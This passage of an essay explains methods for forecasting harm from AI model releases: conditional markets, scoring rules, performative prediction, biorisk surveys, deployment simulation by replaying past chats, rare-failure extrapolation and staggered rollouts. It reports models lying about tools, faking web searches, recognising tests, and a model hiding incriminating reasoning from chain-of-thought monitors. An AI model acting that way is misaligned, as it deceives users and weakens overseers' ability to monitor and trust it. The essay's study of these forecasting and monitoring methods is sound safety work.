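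*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, then ran the experiment. He arranged to reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the market closed. Before the announcement, traders priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. Afterward, the prices and the choice of coin were both correct.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that the early prices were badly biased. He said this happened because traders set a price before new information arrived, and the decision then followed from that information. To avoid this, he advised letting people with inside information trade and having the organiser announce the decision shortly before making it, so that traders needn't fear a later surprise.

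In one version of Dynomight's example, nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that people learn whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. Out of 100 such markets, about 50 close first, and B is flipped in all of them and lands heads in 29.5. In the other 50, people learn B's type first, and B is flipped only in the 29.5 where it always lands heads. That makes 59 heads in 79.5 flips, so a fair price for B is 74 cents. The market would therefore choose B over a coin with a 70% chance of heads, even though B's overall chance is only 59%. Hanson proposes holding a separate market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. This suits AI releases well because developers often decide to wait.

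The two of them disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that the bias appears when the decision draws on information that is missing from the price, and Hanson thinks organisations can usually avoid this. AI developers look like a hard case because their staff learn things about a model up to the day of release and keep most of it private. Letting staff trade would bring that knowledge into the price, but it would also let them profit from harm done by their own product. A forecast made just before release also comes too late for anyone to build safeguards or warn the people who defend computer networks, while an earlier one leaves more time to plan but is more exposed to the bias.

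A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that Hanson's repairs fail even when the market has full control. Each trader knows only part of what the others know, so the market's choice gives traders new information. For example, traders' bets might decide whether a model gets an extra month of safety testing. If approval would mean that many traders suspect the model is unsafe, traders will think harm is more likely with the extra month than without it, and the market may reject testing that would help. The essay concedes that the bias shrinks when traders are well informed, though a developer then needs the market less. It offers little real-world evidence. Ford once ran markets on how customers would rate new car features, and traders were too optimistic about features with low and middling prices. The essay suggests selection bias as the cause, but Ford may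 also have refunded some bets that should have expired worthless.

### Scoring forecasts when only one option happens

Instead of using a market, a developer could pay a forecaster for accuracy, usually with a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the rule is *strictly* proper, as squared error is, any other report has a worse expected score.

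Scoring forecasts by squared error can stop rewarding honesty when the forecasts determine which option is chosen. Suppose a developer must choose between two release plans and takes the one with the lower forecast risk of a serious break-in. The true risk is 50% under plan A and 90% under plan B. If the forecaster reports these numbers, the developer chooses plan A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 95% for plan A and 90% for plan B, the developer chooses plan B, and the expected error falls to 0.09. The forecaster thus gets a better expected score by steering the developer to the more dangerous plan, because its outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast for plan A is never tested, since that plan is never carried out.

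Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the formula doesn't solve this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates their result as saying that no scoring rule that treats the options alike can give the forecaster the right incentives if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Dynomight has a similar theorem for markets. Two traders may agree about everything that happens if the market goes ahead but disagree about what would happen otherwise. Both get a refund if it doesn't go ahead, so they will pay the same price whatever the payout formula.

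Both results assume that the unfavoured option has no chance of happening. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues found a way out by giving it a small one. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) sets out the model: the decision-maker commits in advance to a rule that turns each set of forecasts into a probability for each option. Chen and colleagues divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the option that was taken. If option *i* has probability *D*ᵢ and its forecast would earn an expected score *S*ᵢ, the forecaster's total expectation is

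Σ *D*ᵢ × (*S*ᵢ / *D*ᵢ) = Σ *S*ᵢ.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by shifting the decision. In the example, suppose the developer picks the plan with the lower forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time, and the error is multiplied by 20 in the latter cases. An honest forecaster then has an expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, compared with 0.54 for one who exaggerates plan A's risk.

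The weighting is essential. If the invented developer decides 5% of its releases by coin flip and changes nothing else, the chance of harm given release rises only from 4.4% to 4.7%, because the gate still determines nearly all the decisions. A forecast that counts only the releases decided by coin flip, or weights them properly, gives 10.4%. The coin flips would add only about one expected case of harm per 1,000 models, but sooner or later one would require the developer to release a model that its own tests had flagged and that had a 23.7% chance of harm. I doubt that any board or regulator would agree to that, and nobody should want them to.

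With ten decisions a year, the coin would decide only one every two years. That is far too few to check the forecasts against, but it can still give forecasters a reason to be honest, because any forecast might be scored. Forecasters would have to tolerate rare and very large penalties.

Hanson suggests a cheaper scheme, in which an organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted. For AI this means occasionally holding back a model that has passed, which costs some revenue and harms hardly anyone. A reader of his post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. Judging by the invented developer, they probably would. Its gate holds back 310 models and the 5% rule adds about 35, so the unsafe share of held models falls only from 77% to 70%. Bets that count only the random holds can estimate what would have happened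 if a model that passed had not been released, such as how many break-ins attackers would have managed anyway, but not what happens when a developer releases a model that failed.

Rare payouts also make manipulation easier. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical market on who should get a government contract, in which bets count only in the 1% of cases where a coin flip decides. In the other 99%, officials pick the contractor with the higher price 80% of the time. If a bad contractor stakes *L* to keep its price up and the contract is worth *B*, its expected gain is 0.99 × 0.8*B* − 0.005*L*, so it can stake up to 158 times the value of the contract before it loses money on average. An honest trader on the other side gets paid in one case out of 200. The essay also claims that no payout structure can reveal causal effects that people then act on. That seems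 too strong, since weighted scores do so for a forecaster with no other stake in the decision, though companies do have a large stake in their own releases.

One way to avoid randomising, proposed in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is to have two or more forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss. The decision-maker chooses the option that receives the best forecast from any of them. If one forecaster understates how well plan A would do, a rival can forecast it honestly, get it chosen and gain at the other's expense. A predictable outcome gives no forecaster an advantage, because the rival can predict it equally well. The paper proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best option.

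*Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, considers an expert who recommends one option and forecasts only what will follow from it. They found that a scoring rule that reliably draws out the best recommendation can also reward honesty about how good the outcome will be for the decision-maker on average, but not about other details of the outcome, because rewarding those predictions would tempt the expert to recommend an option whose details are easy to predict. In effect, the expert gets a share in the result, so using such a rule for a release gate requires someone to first put harm, revenue and delay on a single scale. The people deciding on the release may disagree about how to do that.

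### When the forecast itself moves the outcome

Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts aren't performative. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped the assumption. They had in mind AI systems that only answer questions, which some researchers have proposed as a safer design than systems that act. One of their examples is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and if the forecast is *p*, the probability of a run is

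*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. Under the formula, however, a forecaster scored on squared error would do best by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement makes the probability of a run 94.6% and has an expected error of 0.054, the lowest available. A forecast of 10% comes true and has an expected error of 0.09. The best-scoring forecast is therefore slightly false and makes a run very likely, whereas an honest forecast of 10% would have left the bank with a 90% chance of escaping one.

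Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness in some situations, including situations where the world dampens the forecast's influence and only one self-consistent forecast exists. Under mild assumptions about how the world responds, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 100% almost never equals the probability it brings about. They also limited the damage. The gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is at most

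*L*_f × *L*_G / *γ*.

Here *L*_f is the most that the outcome's probability can move per unit of change in the forecast. *G* is the expected score of an honest forecaster at each probability, *L*_G is its steepest slope and *γ* its smallest curvature. A steep slope means the forecaster gains a lot by pushing events towards a probability that scores better, and strong curvature means that misreporting greatly lowers the expected score. For yes-or-no questions with limited influence, one can design a rule with enough curvature, relative to its slope, to make the gap as small as one likes. This is impossible with three or more possible outcomes. In the paper's simulations with the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to squared error, gaps of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

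*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and adds audits to the model to construct rules that don't. A developer can address part of the problem more simply by keeping the forecasts for each option confidential until after the decision. Attackers and customers then can't react to them, and weighted scoring can deal with the forecasts' influence on the decision itself. However, confidentiality also prevents outsiders from challenging the forecasts while doing so would still help.

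### Expert forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that used conditional forecasting. The institute surveyed 22 top generalist forecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 59% of whom reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. It asked them for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if large language models reached certain capabilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

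| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists' answers on the capabilities were similar. The 0.4% figure assumes both sets of safeguards described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Companies would have to keep the weights of the strongest models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get round a model's refusals. Major economies would also require firms that sell custom-made DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

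The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% probably reflects more than the effect of the capability. The participants were asked about a world in which AI passes the virology test by early 2026, and most of them didn't expect that before 2030. In such a world, AI is probably moving faster in general, with stronger models widely available by 2028, and a sensible forecaster would raise the risk estimate for that reason too. So the 1.5% figure doesn't measure how much risk a developer would remove by taking virology skills out of one model.

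The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already met the condition, having matched the top virologists by April 2025. This undermines the 0.3% baseline, because anyone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability must think the capability is at most 20% likely (0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%). One person's forecasts should be consistent in this way, though a group's medians need not be. The experts' risk estimate shouldn't necessarily rise to 1.5%, since they had imagined the news arriving along with many other developments.

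Later evidence moved forecasters a little in the other direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants forecast the results of a randomised trial by the research group Active Site of how much access to language models helps people with laboratory work. Most of them slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also said they would associate a fivefold improvement from AI in a future trial with a doubling of the risk. This is another conditional forecast, since such a result would be evidence about AI in general as well as about laboratory skills.

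The safeguard question comes closer to an interventional forecast, because participants had to assume a level of capability and then estimate how precautions would change the risk. Taken at face value, their answers imply that the precautions remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that the capability adds. But participants could still have treated the precautions as evidence about other conditions. Governments that require screening may be competent in other ways, which would lower the risk, or they may have acted after a narrow escape, which would suggest that the danger was high to begin with.

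A developer deciding whether to release a model can't use the 0.4% figure directly either. It controls access to its own model and the protections against jailbreaks, but governments decide on DNA screening and rivals decide whether to publish their weights. To inform the release decision, the forecast question would have to specify the model, the proposed access and the alternative, and have forecasters assume the precautions they expect from everyone else.

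## Predicting a model's behaviour before release from past use

A developer can answer some questions at a gate from data instead of expert judgement. To estimate how often a new model will lie to users or write forbidden content, it can take messages that people sent to an earlier model and see how the new one replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. *Deployment simulation*, as they call it, means replaying past user conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how it will behave after release. It has five steps:

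1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in software that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. The researchers settle the list of categories and write a grader for each, which is a set of instructions that another AI model uses to decide whether a reply belongs in the category. They then freeze the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category.
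5. If the developer releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the rates.

The usual safety tests can't provide such a forecast because developers choose difficult prompts for them. GPT-5.1 wrote harassing content in response to 29.4% of OpenAI's "challenging prompts", conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave, but in only 0.07% of its replies to ordinary users. Models can also often detect tests, and may behave better as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of each conventional test set as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

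### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing web search results. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

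The simplest prediction is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. In 13 cases across the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI also had results from challenging prompts. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. In three of the challenging prompts' six misses, neither the old nor the new model had failed on any prompt, so the test gave no direction. The simulation's only miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which was forecast to fall but rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies.

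For smaller changes the advantage disappears. In the other 14 cases, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

A harder test is whether the simulation predicts rates better than simply assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4 it did not. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, meaning that two equally good methods would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three). Some categories show why:

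| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous rate. But it was far off on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It forecast a steep fall, but the rate tripled, leaving the forecast 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues scored the forecasts with a proper scoring rule that gives more weight to common behaviours, so the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts worsened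 the score more than the 21-fold error did.

Other summaries of the same forecasts are more favourable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were roughly ten times larger. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over all three releases. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any sensible guess will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

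The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, so it can't use this pattern to decide which forecast to trust.

The history of the GPT-5.4 forecasts also weakens the evidence somewhat. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they found and corrected two mistakes that had both favoured their method. With the original March forecasts, the simulation didn't clearly beat the challenging prompts on predicted rates either (p = 0.13). The final figure is p = 0.047, but they say it should not count as confirmation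 because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

There is less evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI knows of only one new kind in these releases, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release, but this is a result in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these by running a further replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. These conversations had the right mix of topics, so any gap between the replay and the real rate came from the test environment. The gap between this replay and the original forecast came from the change in conversations,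 since both used the same model and the same environment. The two errors multiply:

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay) × (replay / actual).

Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the later replay gives 15 and the real rate is 60. The forecast is too low by a factor of 6. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 4. These two errors can also be in opposite directions and partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both parts were accurate.

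The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay environment and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem. Calculator hacking, for example, involves a browser, and a web search in a replay may not return what it would have returned to the user.

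Changes in what people asked mattered less, which is encouraging, but this was an easy case. OpenAI was replacing one chat model with a moderately better one in the same product, and it measured the outcome between 7 and 21 days after release, which leaves out anyone who took longer to discover new uses. For a typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than they changed from one model to the next, though OpenAI also altered its instructions to the models during those weeks. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations is probably better.

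### Models that act through tools

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. The developer can't test an unreleased model by letting it use these tools on live systems, because the model might cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. The developer also can't easily recreate every file and website as it was when the original user made the request.

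OpenAI has a second model make up the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. To check the realism, they had another model try to tell the real ending of a task from the simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real ending 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

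OpenAI has since used the method for a more consequential release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about internal use and cautions that outside users will use the model differently.

Some of the drop could also come from the monitoring problem mentioned earlier, because the graders relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The same system card reports that Astra can control this reasoning better than its predecessor could and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. OpenAI found this mostly in tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, so the effect may be small in ordinary work.

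### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. To test whether outsiders could make similar forecasts, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. On average, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

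The WildChat conversations were two to three years old, so they also test how well the method works with outdated data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the forecasts held up for ordinary chat but were much worse for six categories linked to tools and longer tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Old conversations are thus a poor guide to kinds of work that people had barely begun to give AI at the time.

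Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Without the chain of thought, Sheahan and Carroll's average error on the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An independent evaluator could therefore roughly check a developer's claims about a chatbot, but would need a newer collection of conversations to check claims about a coding agent.

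### Reactions that a replay leaves out

Replaying the same messages to both models avoids one problem with conditional forecasts, because a difference between the models' replies can't come from a difference in who was using them. The comparison is interventional only for the next reply, and it doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

The user never responds to the new model's reply. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, and one who gets a partial answer may ask for the rest. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from the old model, and the user might have written different messages in response to the new one. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. That may hold for the average chat but not for someone who spends an evening trying to get past the safeguards.

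The replay also contains only requests that people thought worth making to the old model. If that model was bad at finding security holes, few people will have asked it to look for any. A release can also attract new users with new purposes, and that alone can make a forecast wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies to ordinary requests and in 5,000 of every 100,000 replies about breaking into computers. If 0.1% of past requests were about break-ins, the simulation gives an overall rate of 15 per 100,000. If the new model's abilities raise that share to 1%, the real rate will be about 60 per 100,000, even though both separate rates were exactly right. A developer can guard against this by reporting a rate for each kind of request and calculating the overall rate for different mixes.

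Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say that their forecasts depend on the sampled traffic, and that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would stay reliable after a step change in what models can do. A replay also can't show how rival developers or network defenders will respond, or capture [effects among users and on people without access], which a developer can only begin to study once some people have the model.

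The developer's own reaction is easier to deal with. OpenAI says it has used these simulations to choose safeguards and inform deployment decisions. If a high forecast leads OpenAI to retrain the model, that forecast no longer applies, but OpenAI can get a new one by replaying the same conversations with the retrained model. This takes computing time, whereas the forecasters in the earlier incident example needed a quarter's worth of real incidents for each revision.

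### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Many of the worst failures could be rarer than that, and how many occur depends directly on how much access the developer grants. If a model fails seriously once per million queries on average, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

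| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

The model has the same failure rate per query in every row. A developer that lets a few partner firms send 100,000 queries will probably see no failures, but should expect about 100 for every 100 million queries after opening the model to the public. A trial without failures is therefore weak evidence that failures will be rare after public release. Even a model that fails 3 times per 100,000 queries has a 5% chance of no failures in a trial of that size, and it would fail about 3,000 times in 100 million queries.

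In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from a small test. A language model's replies are partly random, so it may refuse a query 99 times and give a harmful answer the hundredth time. The researchers define a query's *elicitation probability* as the share of replies to it that show the harmful behaviour. Two queries that the model refuses on the first try can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest probabilities in the test indicate how close the model is to failing.

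The method extrapolates these highest values. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, which is roughly the value to expect from the worst of *n* queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). A result from extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share *S* of queries scoring above *ψ* follows a straight line at the top end:

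log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, with *a* negative.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set *S* to 1/*n* to get the score to expect from the worst of *n* queries, −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back into a probability.

In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1% and the top 0.1% have at least 1%. With natural logarithms, −log *p* fell from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Another third off gives 3.07, so the worst of 10,000 queries should succeed about 4.6% of the time. For 100,000 queries the figure is about 13%. (The real method fits a line through ten points, which makes it less sensitive to any one of them.)

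From the same curve one can estimate the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour when each gets a single reply. If the queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, this is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

It can be high even if no single query works reliably, because many small chances add up.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. For each, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The researchers made forecasts from small samples and checked them against larger ones. When they went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for the worst query came within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the combinations of sample sizes they tried.

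The other 28% of forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten. Their average error must have exceeded a factor of 1,000, because the average across all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of these large misses probably concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Fewer underestimates are an advantage in a safety forecast, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

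Most of these experiments measured how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies and looked for useful instructions. They correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

Real deployments are also much larger than any of these tests. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million would take five, and nobody has checked whether the trend stays linear that far. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal break that assumption, and so do users who find new purposes for the model.

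Other methods make rare failures easier to observe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model so that it gives harmful replies more often, sampling from the altered version, and correcting for the change. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, each appearance counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The method estimates the risk for a known query but doesn't predict which queries people will send.

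Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth of replies and the next searches near the prompts that produced them, three stages reach a one-in-a-thousand event. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long replies. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

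Staged deployment can shorten the extrapolation. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use and updating the forecast as queries come in. A developer could then use each stage to forecast the next, which might be ten times larger instead of 100,000 times larger. The forecast would still depend on the next group of users sending similar queries to the last, and 20 partner firms are unlikely to send the queries that a criminal would.

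## Estimating the effects of full release from a partial one

Once some people have a model, the developer can measure what they do with it and what happens to everyone else, which replaying past conversations cannot show. The developer can then try to estimate the effects of full release by scaling up these measurements, but this is accurate only if early users are like later ones and the effects of giving someone access don't depend on how many other people have it. For example, if giving the model to 10% of customers raises incidents by 1.2 a month, scaling up predicts that giving it to all of them would raise incidents by 12 a month.

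### Why the effect doesn't grow in proportion

The first users are rarely typical. A developer picks partner firms it trusts, and people who join a waiting list usually expect to benefit from the product. The general public includes people with less use for the model and people with worse intentions.

One person's access also affects other people, sometimes including those without access. Statisticians call this *interference*. Suppose 10 of 100 freelance translators get a model and each wins 5 extra jobs a month, all of them from the other 90. If a trial measured only those 10, the estimated gain would be 5 jobs a month per person. If all 100 had the model, the average gain would be zero, because there would be no more jobs than before.

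Interference can also hide an effect. Suppose there were 10 security incidents per 1,000 companies each month before a release. Once 20% of companies have the model, the rate is 14 among those companies and 12.5 among the rest, because attackers who get hold of the model target both groups. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of 1.5 incidents per 1,000 companies, but the average across all companies has risen by 2.8.

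Wider access also has effects that a small trial doesn't. The price of software hardly moves when only a few firms can write it cheaply, but it falls when every firm can, and so does the profit from writing more. Schools rewrite their exams and insurers their policies only once a tool is common, and these changes may take years.

### Fitting a curve through the stages

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) presents a way to estimate the effect of full access without knowing who affects whom. The method uses a *staggered rollout*, in which randomly chosen people get access in stages. The paper's example is LinkedIn testing a feature on 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of users over five days.

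The method tracks the average outcome over the whole population, with and without access. Some effects need only one person to have the model. Others need two, as when one user publishes a trick for getting past the safeguards and another user tries it. If a random share *p* of people have access, the chance that any given person has it is *p*, and the chance that two given people both have it is *p*². The expected average outcome is therefore

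*F*(*p*) = *a* + *bp* + *cp*²,

with terms in *p*³ and higher powers if some effects need larger groups. The size of the largest group that matters is the degree of the polynomial, *β*. It takes *β* + 1 readings to determine the curve, including one from before the release, and its value at *p* = 1 is the forecast for full access.

Suppose the developer in the security example chooses companies at random and measures 10 incidents with no access, 11.2 at 10% access and 12.8 at 20%. A straight line through the first two points gives 22 incidents at full access, but it gives only 12.4 at 20%, which is below the measured 12.8. The only quadratic through all three points is *F*(*p*) = 10 + 10*p* + 20*p*², which gives 40 incidents at full access. The squared term represents effects that need two users. It accounts for 0.2 of the 1.2 extra incidents at 10% access, but 20 of the 30 at full access.

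The method relies on several assumptions, which an AI release may not meet:

- Chance decides who gets access at each stage. Twenty hand-picked partner firms don't qualify. A lottery among people on a waiting list does, but only for forecasts about people on that list.
- Effects come from small groups of users. Cortez and colleagues note that this generally excludes thresholds, such as harm that begins only when half of a person's contacts have the model, and saturation, where additional users eventually make no difference.
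- The network of who affects whom is fixed, and so are the effects. If attackers improve with practice, the reading at 10% and the reading at 20% belong to different curves.

Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu tested the method only on simulated data without measurement error. Its estimates were right on average, while the standard comparisons stayed biased no matter how many people took part.

### Small stages and time trends

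If the last reading in the example is 12.9 instead of 12.8, the forecast moves from 40 to 44.5. To see why, write the forecast as a weighted sum of the readings:

36 × 10 − 80 × 11.2 + 45 × 12.8 = 40.

The weight on the reading at share *pₜ* is the product of (1 − *pₛ*)/(*pₜ* − *pₛ*) over all the other shares *pₛ*. When the stages are close together, the denominators are small, so the weights are very large. The table shows what happens if each reading is typically off by 0.1, independently of the others.

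| Shares with access | Weights on the readings | Typical error at full access |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 1%, 2% | 4,851, −9,800, 4,950 | 1,200 |
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 36, −80, 45 | 9.9 |
| 0%, 25%, 50% | 3, −8, 6 | 1.0 |

Cortez and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of the estimate that, with equal steps up to a final share *p*, grows as (*β*/*p*)²ᵝ. Halving the final share multiplies the bound by 4 for a straight line, by 16 for a quadratic and by 64 for a cubic. Random error shrinks as more people take part, so a company with hundreds of millions of users might get a usable forecast from a small share of them, but a developer with a few dozen business customers could not. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu recommend choosing a low degree when in doubt. In the example, a lower degree would make the forecast steadier, but if the quadratic is right, the resulting forecast of 22 is too low by nearly half.

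Because access grows over time, anything else that grows over time can look like an effect of access. Suppose the model has no effect, but incidents are rising by 1 a month for other reasons. Readings of 10, 11 and 12 then lead to a forecast of 20 at full access. A single bad month can distort the forecast more than a steady trend. If the straight line is the true relation, the reading at 20% access should be 12.4. If an unrelated wave of attacks adds 0.4 incidents that month, the reading becomes 12.8 and the forecast rises from 22 to 40. Adding participants doesn't help, since the wave affects all of them.

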